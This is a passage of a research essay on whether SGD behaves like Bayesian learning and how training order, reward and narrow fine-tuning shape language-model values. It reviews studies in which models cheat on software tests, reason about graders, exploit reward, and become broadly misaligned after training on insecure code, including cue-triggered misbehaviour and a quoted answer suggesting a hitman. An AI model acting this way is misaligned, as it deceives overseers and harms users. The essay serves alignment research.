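The Bayesian argument about order applies to real networks only to the extent that SGD behaves like Bayesian learning. An early argument for a connection relies on the noise in SGD's steps. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives the condition under which SGD would sample from a posterior. The noise would have to be equally strong in every direction and at every setting of the weights, and have the right overall level. In a neural network the noise is generally stronger in some directions than in others, so the condition is an idealisation. *Math for AI safety* mentions a more recent link, in which Khan and Rue derive SGD and many other optimisers as approximations to a single Bayesian rule.

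Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, looked for the connection experimentally. In their main test, they trained a million networks from random starting weights to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 training images. They stopped each run when the network classified every training image correctly, then recorded its answers on 100 new images, for which there are about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers. They estimated the posterior probability of each set with a standard approximation for very wide networks.

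The two distributions were very close. For the most common sets of answers, the probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average set has a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. 913 sets appeared in both samples and made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. The average error on new images was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for other architectures, data sets and optimisers. They conclude that the bias towards good answers comes mainly from the network's architecture and only secondarily from SGD.

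This is good evidence that SGD resembles Bayesian learning when the training images come in random order, but much weaker evidence about path dependence. The comparison averages over a million random starts, and a single run can still depend heavily on its start even if the runs as a group match the posterior. None of the networks was trained on, say, all the small digits before the large ones. The new images also came from the same source as the training images, so the comparison didn't test the networks in a changed situation, like that of the mouse whose cheese has moved.

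Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to describe what SGD does differently from a Bayesian learner. They model the late stage of training as a slow spread through porous rock, in which the pores are the regions of good weights. Besides the LLC of a region, they use a second number, the spectral dimension, which describes how much of the room there SGD actually gets to as time passes. If training settles down, the chance of finding it at weights w within a region is

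p(w) ∝ exp(−γL(w) / D),

where L is the loss, γ is a constant, and D measures how freely SGD moves around in the region. The Bayesian posterior has exp(−nL(w)) in the same place. The two are therefore related by a power that depends on D, an adjustment that statisticians call tempering. SGD ends up in some regions more often than the posterior would suggest because it can't easily reach the others.

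To test this, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many identical small networks to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points, and sorted the solutions into clusters. SGD favoured one cluster more than the approximate posterior did, and the adjustment removed almost all of the difference. But the adjustment contains a length scale chosen by checking which values fitted the SGD runs, so the close match is weaker evidence than it looks. Their other tests measured how far the weights move late in training, and the model predicted this well for several language and vision networks. The paper doesn't explicitly cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

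Hennick and De Baerdemacker's model largely assumes that the order of training doesn't matter. They argue that, under mild conditions, the distribution that training settles into does not depend on the early stage of training, though they acknowledge that noise could prevent training from settling at all. Their formula also applies only within a region where the local learning coefficient (LLC) is roughly constant. Early training could still determine which region the network enters, and the formula would then describe where in that region it settles.

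### When SGD does not follow the posterior

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a network small enough to compare the two kinds of learning solution by solution. The network is trained to reconstruct six numbers after passing them through a layer of only two units. Only one of the six numbers is nonzero in each sample. The network represents each number by an arrow in a plane, and in its typical solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five of the numbers and leaves out the sixth. A hexagon represents all six, which lowers the loss from 0.069 to 0.048 but raises the LLC from 7 to 8.5.

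The free energy formula predicts that the posterior will switch from pentagons to hexagons at about 600 samples. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior, they found the switch between 600 and 700. This is a rare case where researchers could calculate the LLCs exactly and check the predicted transition. Chen and colleagues warn, however, that the match means little below 400 samples.

Chen and colleagues then trained the network by SGD on 1,000 samples, starting many of the runs close to a square arrangement. The loss stayed level for long periods between sudden drops, and the estimated LLC rose with each drop. They saw some runs go from squares to pentagons but none go from a pentagon to a hexagon, although the posterior favours the hexagon with that many samples. They suggest that the two solutions may be far apart or separated by a barrier of high loss, so that the step is possible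 but very unlikely at any given moment. A network that has become a pentagon can then stay one, so in this case the path of training decides the outcome.

Because of cases like this, Chen and colleagues propose only a limited link between the two kinds of learning. Their "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis" is that when SGD moves from one solution to another, the posterior also has a transition between them at some number of samples. But the posterior can also have transitions that SGD never makes.

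The hypothesis is easier to satisfy than it may seem, because a transition in their sense occurs whenever two solutions swap places in the order of probability, even if a third solution is more probable than both. Elliott's mice therefore don't refute it, although they spent a long time seeking the corner, a phase that an ideal learner would apparently have skipped. By the main terms of the free energy formula, any change that lowers the loss and raises the LLC has a crossing point somewhere. A sudden change to a solution that is both more accurate and simpler would count against the hypothesis. Chen and colleagues found no clear example, but their analysis was inconclusive for two of the changes between square arrangements. Even if the hypothesis is true, we can't use it to predict when SGD will make a change or which of several changes it will make first, and those are the points at which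 early training could matter.

### When an agent's choices determine its lessons

The Bayesian argument also assumes that the samples are fixed, but in reinforcement learning the policy helps select them. The twin mice would take different paths through the same mazes and collect different rewards, so even an ideal Bayesian learner would learn from different episodes in the two cases.

A single fork is enough to show how an early preference can slow down later learning. (This too is an invented example.) Suppose that a mouse goes left with probability p = σ(w), and that going left now brings a reward of 0.5 and going right a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the average policy-gradient update changes w by

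0.1 × p(1 − p) × (0.5 − 1).

A mouse with no preference has p = 0.5, and its weight w falls by 0.0125 per update. Suppose that in its earlier mazes only the left path led to cheese, and that this raised w to 4. The mouse goes left 98% of the time, and w falls by only about 0.0009 per update, because the mouse rarely finds out what is on the right. It needs about 1,250 average updates to become indifferent. If the earlier mazes had raised w to 7, it would need about 22,000.

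The preference eventually wears off, but the delay grows exponentially with the strength of the preference, and real training may stop first. In the two-lesson example, by contrast, training on a mixture of the lessons corrected the second network quickly because the network received both lessons however it behaved. Shard theorists add that an agent that can plan may deliberately avoid the right-hand path. A posterior calculated from enough episodes on both paths would favour going right, with no extra delay for a mouse that once preferred the left.

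### Data order in language models

Most recent experiments on order use language models that learn from fixed text, so this feedback is missing. The experiments still show how much the order of the same data can matter.

In pretraining, where a model first learns to predict large amounts of text, the effects of training order seem narrow. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares random order with several planned orders for models of 14 to 410 million weights. One order, based on the variety of verbs, raised accuracy on one kind of question construction by about 9 percentage points on average. The gain was largest in the smallest models, and the largest model did not benefit. Another order, based on the age at which people learn words, had no consistent effect on grammar test scores.

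*A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) reports a controlled comparison for later training on instructions. The two runs in each pair used the same examples, number of steps and random seed, and differed only in the order of two blocks. In one case, putting one source last raised the score on the target task by 7.75 points compared with shuffling the two sources together. But the researchers could not predict such effects in general. A proposed rule for their size, based on how much each source helps or harms the other, failed for five of the other pairs.

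Training order also leaves traces in a model that may not affect its behaviour. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes models that learned six sets of facts one after another. In one version of the experiment, a simple classifier given only a model's internal activity could distinguish items in the first set from items in the last about 85% of the time. When the model had learned all six sets mixed together, the classifier was right only half the time, no better than chance. The result doesn't show that this record of training order influences the model's choices, as a value would.

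The effect of the random seed appears to depend on the stage of training. Sweeney cites a 2020 study by Dodge and colleagues in which the random order of the data contributed substantially to differences between fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early language model. For pretraining, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work that found the course of learning surprisingly stable across seeds. A long pretraining run on well-shuffled data resembles the mixed training that erased the effect of order in the two-lesson example, while a short fine-tuning stage offers much less opportunity to erase that effect.

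### Content and timing in alignment pretraining

Tice and colleagues studied a question closer to values, which was whether a language model behaves worse because it was trained on so much text about AI systems behaving badly. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words), followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. Some models also received synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a tempting choice and acts well, while others received documents in which it acts badly. The researchers then asked each model to choose, as an AI assistant, between two actions in thousands of imaginary situations.

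The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 9% for the model whose training included documents about well-behaved AIs, 51% for the one with documents about badly behaved AIs, and 31% for a model whose training text excluded most discussion of AI. On a separate set of questions, for which nobody had written matching documents, the good examples reduced the rate from 40% to 6%, but the bad examples made no difference. After further training as an assistant, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the model with good examples.

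The models in these comparisons had read different things, so the comparisons show the effect of content, not order. To study timing, Tice and colleagues also added the good examples only during the last 9% of pretraining, or only during a short extra stage at the end. Before assistant training, adding the examples later had a larger effect. After assistant training, the model that had received good examples throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model that received them only at the very end.

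The timing result is hard to interpret because the amount of data changed too. The first of these models had about 5.5 billion tokens of good examples and the second only 500 million. The second model's late text worked nearly as well, which suggests that late text has more effect, but the extra 5 billion tokens may also have been unnecessary. The two late versions received the same 500 million tokens, but the examples made up about 1% of the text at that stage in one version and half in the other. A difference between these two could come from the concentration as easily as from the timing. Each condition also had only one training run, because pretraining is expensive.

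After assistant training, the model that had seen text about badly behaved AIs throughout pretraining was less misaligned than the ordinary model. This does not fit a simple picture in which early exposure builds a lasting tendency. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer concept of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. In that case, the early text would change how the model responds to later training, making it better behaved even though the text described bad behaviour.

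### The same text in opposite orders

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested order more directly. They trained copies of a partly pretrained model with about a billion weights on two more blocks of text. One block was ordinary web text, and the other, the safety text, was harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. Some copies were trained on the safety text last and others first. All the copies then received the same instruction training, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and the same preference training. The preference training used pairs of better and worse answers to teach helpfulness, and tended to weaken refusal as a side effect.

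| Set of harmful requests | Refusals lost, safety text last (points) | Refusals lost, safety text first (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest-unsafe | 34.8 | 50.7 |

Both groups were trained on the same text, so its content cannot explain the difference between them. Copies trained on the safety text first lost about as much refusal as copies never trained on it. The figures are averages over three seeds.

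In a related comparison, one group of models finished pretraining on safety text alone and another on web text alone. After instruction training, they scored within about a point of each other on refusal, general ability and following instructions. The same preference training then lowered the web group's refusal score by 32.2 points and the safety group's by 24.0. Both groups also went through reinforcement learning that rewarded them for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. They learned the task equally well, but the web group's refusal score fell by 16.9 points and the safety group's by only 6.1.

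The two-weight network shows how models can match on every test and still respond differently to further training. The networks at (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) are both perfect on lesson B. If both are then trained on a third lesson, with the input (1, 0) and the target 0, only w₁ changes, and it falls to 0. The first network's output on B falls from 1 to 0, but the second network's falls only to 0.5. How much of B each network retains depends on what lesson B left unchanged from earlier training. Lu and colleagues did not look for such a free direction inside their models, so this is only a possible explanation of what they found.

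The protected behaviour was also cruder than the phrase "values safety" would suggest. Models trained on the safety text last refused more harmless requests too, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful their answers were. Another group, trained last on text about how AI systems ought to behave, gained no consistent protection, even though that text contained more explicit refusal language.

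These results give shard theory mixed support. They show that past training can affect how a system responds to new training even when the effect is not visible in its current behaviour, as one would expect if earlier training had built up influences that the tests did not activate. But in this experiment the last text mattered and the effect of the earlier text faded, whereas Pope and Turner's examples emphasise values that form early and then lead the system to preserve them. The models had no chance to do this, because they did not choose which text they were trained on next.

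There is some evidence that behaviour learned early in training can return after later training. Tice and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ji and colleagues in which language models resisted further training and tended to revert to behaviour they had learned in pretraining. But pretraining usually supplies most of the data as well as coming first, so the behaviour could persist because of the amount of data rather than the order of training.

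Quantity also mattered in the experiments of Lu and colleagues, who kept the final block at 500 million tokens but added it to models already trained on more text. When the block was about 1% as large as the earlier training, safety text reduced the loss of refusal by 9.1 points. The reduction was 3.0 points at 0.1%, with a wide spread between seeds, and about 0.5 points at 0.01%, after four trillion tokens. The late examples used by Tice and colleagues were also only about 0.1% as large as the earlier training, yet they had a large effect, perhaps because they dealt with the same situations as the test questions. The relative size of the final training is therefore not enough to predict its effect.

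## Whether an agent can come to value what it never tried

The mouse that had learned to go left at the fork still went right now and then, and each visit weakened its preference for left a little. If it had never gone right, nothing would have corrected that preference. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner applies this point to the pursuit of reward. He argues that if an agent has never acted in order to get reward, training has had no chance to strengthen that motive, however much reward the agent has collected.

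### Turner's argument

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For example, such a person would rather have the brain's reward signal for eating pizza than the pizza.

Suppose Turner's rubbish-collecting robot gets its reward when someone presses a button, and it later learns what the button does. Turner sees no reason why it would then try to press the button, because reward has strengthened its routines for tidying, not thoughts of getting reward. One could object that the robot might have thought early on, "if tidying leads to reward, tidy". Turner replies that in a blue room it might equally have thought, "if tidying leads to a blue wall, tidy".

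Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learner finds the policy with the highest return. Value iteration, for example, keeps an estimate of future reward for every situation and repeatedly passes high estimates back to the situations that lead there. If a drug on the far side of the world were rewarding enough, its value would eventually spread back to the agent's current situation, and the agent would travel to get it. But these guarantees require more thorough exploration than a real agent can manage. Turner points out that an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself.

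He also rejects the argument that training must produce reward optimizers because it selects for high reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet most people don't care primarily about it. If an agent gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for seeking reward.

This reply works only while reward matches the task, and critics of the essay pointed out that it rarely matches perfectly. Where a grader makes mistakes, an agent that does what it expects the grader to reward will score higher than one that just does the task, so gradient descent should favour the first agent over time. However, this objection assumes that the agent sometimes exploits such a mistake during training, which again depends on exploration.

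Turner has a separate argument for agents that understand their own training. A robot that cares about tidy rooms could leave the button alone because it foresees how pressing it would change its values, like the people in Udell's example who avoid heroin. This robot considers pressing the button and rejects it, whereas the earlier one had no motive to consider it. Turner accepts that a robot that pressed the button by accident early in training would become more likely to press it again. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict what pressing it would do.

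### How the posterior judges an untried policy

The posterior in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* covers every policy the network can express, including those no agent has ever followed. A learner that knew each policy's exact regret would come to favour pressing the button once the gain outweighed any extra complexity, whatever it had done before. This appears to contradict Turner.

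Even so, the favoured policy might not be a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. When Turner criticised the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio for claiming that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers, a commenter suggested that Bengio might have meant only that training searches for policies with high reward. Turner thought Bengio's slides made the stronger claim that trained policies pursue reward. The posterior concerns only the search, because it ranks policies by regret and complexity, and a policy can have low regret without representing reward.

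A real learner must also estimate regret from the episodes it has seen. Elliott and colleagues define the regret of one episode τ as

g(τ) = V*(s₀) − r(τ),

where r(τ) is the return and V*(s₀) is the best achievable average return from the starting position s₀. To judge a policy with weights w from episodes that other policies produced, they use

Gₙ(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ [q_w(τᵢ) / q_wᵢ(τᵢ)] g(τᵢ).

Here q_w(τᵢ) is the probability that the policy being evaluated would produce episode i, and q_wᵢ(τᵢ) is the probability under the policy that did produce it. The first divided by the second is called an importance weight. If the old policy turned left half the time and the new one would do so 90% of the time, an episode consisting of one left turn gets a weight of 1.8. The environment's probabilities cancel, so computing the weight requires only the policies' action probabilities.

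The estimate equals the true regret when averaged over all the data that might have been collected, provided the old policies gave some chance to every episode the new policy could produce. If that chance is tiny, a realistic amount of data may be badly misleading.

### A lever that the agent never pulls

An invented example, which Elliott and colleagues do not discuss, shows how. An agent makes one choice per episode. The usual route pays 1, a lever pays 10, and a pit pays nothing. The agent's policy chooses the lever once in 100,000 episodes and the pit equally rarely. The probability that it never pulls the lever in 10,000 episodes is

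(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90.

The agent has about an 82% chance of trying neither the lever nor the pit. If it tries neither, the policy gradient has no reward from the lever to credit to anything, as Turner's argument requires.

The best achievable return is 10, so every observed episode has a regret of 9. The estimate for any other policy is therefore about 9 times the probability that it takes the usual route.

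| Policy | True regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always the usual route | 9 | about 9 |
| Always the lever | 0 | 0 |
| Always the pit | 10 | 0 |

Neither the lever policy nor the pit policy could have produced any of the observed episodes, so every importance weight is zero and so is each policy's estimated regret. That estimate is right for the lever only by luck. The posterior multiplies each policy's prior weight by exp(−nGₙ), which favours both policies over the usual route by a factor of about e^90,000 but can't distinguish the lever, the best alternative, from the pit, the worst.

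A single fall into the pit would have an importance weight of 100,000 and a regret of 10, so it would add 100,000 × 10 / 10,000 = 100 to the pit policy's estimate, which is ten times the true value. An agent falls into the pit 0.1 times on average in 10,000 episodes, so the estimate averages 0.1 × 100 = 10, the true value, even though hardly any single dataset gives a figure near that value. To be 99% sure of pulling the lever at least once, the agent would need about 460,000 episodes. The theorem of Elliott and colleagues is consistent with this because it describes what happens as the number of episodes goes to infinity.

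The calculation also used a number that the agent could not have learned from its episodes, the best return, V*, of 10. An agent that had only ever received 1 might take that to be the best possible. All three policies would then have an estimated regret of zero, and the choice between them would depend on complexity and the prior. The theorem would also no longer apply, because pulling the lever would return more than the supposed maximum. If the agent left out V* and counted reward as negative cost, the posterior would favour the usual route over both untried actions by a factor of about e^10,000. Subtracting a constant does not change how the policies rank when the averages are exact, but when the data omit the lever and the pit, the constant determines whether the posterior favours untried actions or avoids them.

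The ideal learner therefore has no special access to the lever's value. It favours the lever when given the exact regret, but only because the regret already contains that information. With only the agent's experience, it has no more basis than the policy gradient for favouring the lever over the pit.

### How a baseline affects untried actions

Turner's account also needs a correction, because training can make an action more probable without the agent ever trying it. Many policy gradient methods subtract a baseline, usually an estimate of the average return, from each episode's return. The difference is called the advantage. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) explains that the learning rate and the advantage both scale each update. If an episode's return is below the baseline, the advantage is negative and the chosen action becomes less probable. Since the probabilities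 must add up to 1, other actions become more probable.

Turner's essay originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew that claim because it isn't always true, and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations.

The lever example shows how large an effect a baseline can have. Suppose the policy stores one score for each action, the learning rate is 0.1, and the agent takes the usual route in all 10,000 episodes.

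| Baseline | Advantage of the usual route | Change in the probability of the lever | Change in the probability of the pit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | −3% | −3% |
| 1 | 0 | none | none |
| 10 | −9 | +37% | +37% |

These are relative changes, so even in the last row the agent would pull the lever only about once in 73,000 episodes. A baseline of 10 again requires knowing the best return, and it results from running gradient descent on the regret estimate of Elliott and colleagues. A baseline equal to the average return would be very close to 1 and hardly change anything. In every row, the change is the same for the lever and the pit, so a baseline can push an agent away from what it has been doing but can't make it value the lever in particular.

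The first pull has a much larger effect. According to *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, the size of an update is proportional to

√(1 − 2P + C),

where P is the probability of the chosen action and C is the sum of the squares of all the actions' probabilities. This is about 0.000024 for the usual route and 1.41 for the lever, so for the same advantage a pull changes the scores about 58,000 times as much. With no baseline, one pull would make the lever about seven times as probable. That is still only once in 13,500 episodes, so the agent could easily go a long time before pulling it again.

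An agent trained by SGD can miss a policy that the Bayesian posterior would favour, because SGD starts from one set of weights and does not search all policies. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, describes a "rich-get-richer" effect in which the final solution can depend heavily on the strategies a model explores first. Geodesic therefore studies the dispositions that language models already have when intensive reinforcement learning begins.

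### Models that already know about reward

The premise that an agent has never tried to get reward is weaker for language models. As Turner later accepted, they already have the concept of reward when reinforcement begins, so even in an early episode their reasoning can include a guess about what the grader is looking for. His rule about reinforcement can still hold, but pretraining makes the first attempt far more likely. If the agent in the lever example had read about levers and initially pulled this one in 1% of episodes, it would pull it about 100 times in 10,000 episodes, and ordinary reinforcement could then make the pulls more frequent.

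Training on a wide range of tasks could have a similar effect. Turner noted in 2022 that if an agent is trained both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, both tasks might strengthen its reward-directed thinking, while only one would strengthen each specific skill. He added that such training selects equally hard for doing the tasks themselves. *Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, presents a mathematical toy model in which reward-seeking reasoning can come to dominate, however improbable it is at the start, if the training tasks are diverse enough. The boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of starting probability and task diversity, so each tenfold fall in the starting probability requires diversity to grow by a roughly constant factor. The post offers this as a hypothesis about real models.

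Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses a related picture in which a motivation "votes for" actions it predicts will lead to some result, and training strengthens the motivations that go with high reward. This sounds much like the bidding of shards, but Redwood uses the picture only to predict a model's behaviour and does not claim that anything inside the network corresponds to a motivation. In *Fitness-Seekers*, Redwood adds that reward-seeking is a natural guess because it is a simple goal that needs no roundabout reasoning, though the same is true of several neighbouring goals. A singular learning theorist might also expect simplicity to help such goals, but a goal that is simple to describe does not necessarily have a low LLC.

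### Evidence that models reason about graders

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents it investigated seemed mainly interested in how the scorer in their evaluation worked.

It is harder to tell whether such models value reward itself. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that reasoned at great length about the environment's real purpose in almost any interaction, especially when reward came up. Researchers would normally use honesty tests to find out whether a model seeks reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. But this model's reasoning about what the testers wanted it to think they wanted had so many layers that the text would support nearly any interpretation.

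Models also differ in how readily they learn to exploit a grader. For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI, a research group, built a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to get models to cheat through reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used do not readily generalize cheating from one problem to another. When they trained models on examples instead, GPT-OSS models generalized it much more easily. If they are right, the same rewards could produce a general interest in exploits in one model and a few isolated tricks in another.

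Sympathetic readers of Turner's essay disagree about what cheating shows. Olli Järviniemi ranked it among the best posts of its year, later withdrew his review, and then reinstated it with a clarification. He still thinks that reward does not by definition become a model's goal, but he considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely and counts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on software tests as a real example. Turner defines reward-seeking more strictly. A model that cheats to pass a test may care about passing, about appearing to finish the job, or about the reward that follows, and these motives lead to different behavior only when the model has to choose between them.

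## How far a trained value spreads beyond its training situations

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests might cheat only there, or it might become less honest in general. Shard theory suggests that the cheating will mostly stay with coding tests. Reward strengthens computations in the contexts where they are active, so their influence should be strongest in similar contexts. But in singular learning theory, internal model selection favours the simplest solution that fits the data, and "cheat" may be simpler than "cheat on coding tests", so the cheating could spread.

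Neither theory can firmly predict how far a trained value will spread without further measurements. Shard theory needs a measure of how similar two contexts are to the network. A context includes the network's internal inputs, so careless code and cruel remarks are similar contexts if the network represents them in much the same way, even if they look different to a person. Singular learning theory needs the local learning coefficient of each solution, which people can't reliably estimate from which rule seems shorter to state. Without these measurements, a shard theorist can explain a wide spread by assuming some hidden similarity, and a singular learning theorist can explain a narrow one by assuming the narrow solution was simpler.

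The main experiments use language models and were not designed to test either theory. Most of the models learned from example answers rather than rewards. Shard theory extends to this case fairly naturally, because training a model to give an answer changes the weights in the same direction as rewarding it for that answer.

### Insecure code and bad behaviour elsewhere

In emergent misalignment, training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and his colleagues first reported it in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw, with no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. They also asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another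 model to judge the answers. One misaligned answer advised a user who was tired of her husband to consider hiring a hitman. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, report that after training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time and weaker models almost never did. Models did not become misaligned in this way when they were trained on secure code, on complying with harmful requests, or on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Since the code was identical in that last case, the researchers suggest that the misalignment depends on the intention the answers seem to reveal.

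How far a trained value spreads also depends on how closely a prompt's format matches the training data. In another experiment, researchers told a model to be evil, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the results without the instruction. The fine-tuned models misbehaved most when they had to answer in the same format as the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that for GPT-4o trained on insecure code, the rate of misbehavior rises from 20% to 65% when the prompts resemble coding tasks.

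Shard theory gives reason to expect this rise, but the rise is only modest evidence for it, because almost any account of learning implies that a network will behave more as it did in training when its inputs look more like the training data. Neither theory predicted the 20% rate on unrelated questions, which surprised even researchers in the field. In hindsight, a shard theorist can say that training strengthened an influence already attached to a general concept of malice, and a singular learning theorist can say that general malice was the simpler solution.

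It is also unclear what the models had learned to value, if anything. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, unlike the mouse's run for the corner.

Copies of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct fine-tuned on secure code and on insecure code began to differ after about 40 steps. From then on, the copies trained on insecure code became steadily more likely to choose misaligned answers. This looks more like gradual strengthening than a sudden transition, though both could occur.

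### Why the general solution is easier to learn

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Edward Turner (not Alex Turner, the shard theorist), Anna Soligo and colleagues asked why models become misaligned in general when their training data require bad behavior in only one domain. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

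To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, the researchers penalized it for changing its answers on other subjects. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The penalty had to be strong. With a weaker one, the model seemed well behaved, but the general misalignment reappeared when the researchers scaled up the changes to its weights.

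They compared the narrow and general solutions in two ways:

- **Efficiency** is how low a training loss a solution reaches for a given size of change to the weights. The general solution reached a lower loss on the medical data, with a smaller change.
- **Stability** is how well a solution withstands noise. The researchers added random noise to the trained weights, and the narrow solution's loss always rose faster.

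Both results held for all three fine-tuning methods tested. When training continued without the penalty, the narrow models became generally misaligned again.

A model that gives bad answers on every topic fits bad medical advice better than a model that gives them only on medicine. One of the researchers suggested a possible reason in the comments: the narrow model has to recognise a medical question before it misbehaves, and each failure to do so adds a lot to its loss. Suppose it recognises 95% of medical questions and gives the expected bad answer a probability of 0.9 on those, but only 0.001 on the rest. The general model gives that answer a probability of 0.8 every time. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at about 0.86, but its average loss is 0.45 against the general model's 0.22, because the logarithm heavily penalises very low probabilities. A reader doubted that a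 capable model would fail to recognise medical questions so often.

Another commenter thought changing a model's personality is easier than teaching it a conditional rule, because the rule requires the model to learn a relation between input and output.

This comparison comes closer than the other language-model studies to what singular learning theory describes. The noise test resembles the usual method of estimating the LLC. But Edward Turner and his colleagues did not estimate the LLC, and an estimate might not have been meaningful for the narrow solution, because training moved away from it as soon as the penalty was removed. The result can also be explained without complexity, since the general solution had the lower loss and accuracy alone would favour it. The experiment did not test the theory's more distinctive claim, that a simple solution can win despite a higher loss.

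Another result is awkward for both theories. The researchers mixed the bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects, and the model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. When only a twelfth was bad, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. So much good advice on other subjects should heavily penalize a solution that gives bad advice on every subject. It should also have made it easy for separate influences to form for separate subjects. A singular learning theorist could reply that there were too few samples to reach the crossing point, but nobody can locate that point without the LLCs.

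In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule in one narrow fine-tuning task to look for alternative solutions. They found no strong examples of a model that was better aligned in general and had a similar or lower training loss.

### Behaviour that returns with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing harmless data into the training set can stop general misalignment from showing up on standard tests, but particular cues can still trigger misalignment. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on various mixes of harmful and harmless examples, then tested each model with ordinary questions and with questions that resembled its harmful training examples.

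| Model and training data | Cue in the test | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recipes, 20% of them for poisonous fish dishes | Fishing or the sea | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, the rest helpful chat | Answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Answer as a Python string | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
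| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | A note about preparing a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The models' misbehaviour depended on a narrow cue, but when the cue was present, it spread beyond the subject they were trained on. For example, a model trained on poisonous fish recipes could give harmful answers about making money in the maritime industry.

This result fits shard theory's context-dependent influences well. It also agrees with singular learning theory, which predicts that training will favor a more complex, conditional solution over the unconditional one once the data distinguish them, as the harmless chat did here. Neither theory explains in advance why 10% of ordinary chat was enough to keep GPT-4o's general misalignment below 0.4%, when mixing in five times as much good advice as bad failed in the medical experiment. Code and chat may be easier for a model to tell apart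 than two kinds of advice, but the two experiments also used different models.

Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on insecure code first and then on harmless chat. After 10,000 harmless examples, the coding cue produced misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time. If they again used 6,000 examples of insecure code, it made up 37.5% of the total. Training on mixtures with 20% to 90% insecure code gave rates of 22% to 25%. The total amounts of data may have differed, but the gap is large, and an ideal Bayesian learner would learn the same thing regardless of order. This is better evidence for path dependence than for either theory's account of how values spread.

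On some individual questions, however, the rate of misaligned answers with the cue rose and then fell as the share of insecure code increased. Repeated runs showed the same pattern.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

If a cue can keep bad behaviour out of ordinary conversation, a developer might supply the cue on purpose. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) began each training example with a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation) that asked for the unwanted trait, then left the prompt out when they tested the model. In their simplest experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. The model would normally learn both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered other questions in English but still often used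 capitals.

Training with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three different datasets, although the models still learned the narrow behaviour they were taught. One of the datasets contained only harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. A placebo prompt, worded much like an effective one but with no mention of flawed code, had no such effect. Tan and colleagues think that a suitable prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general.

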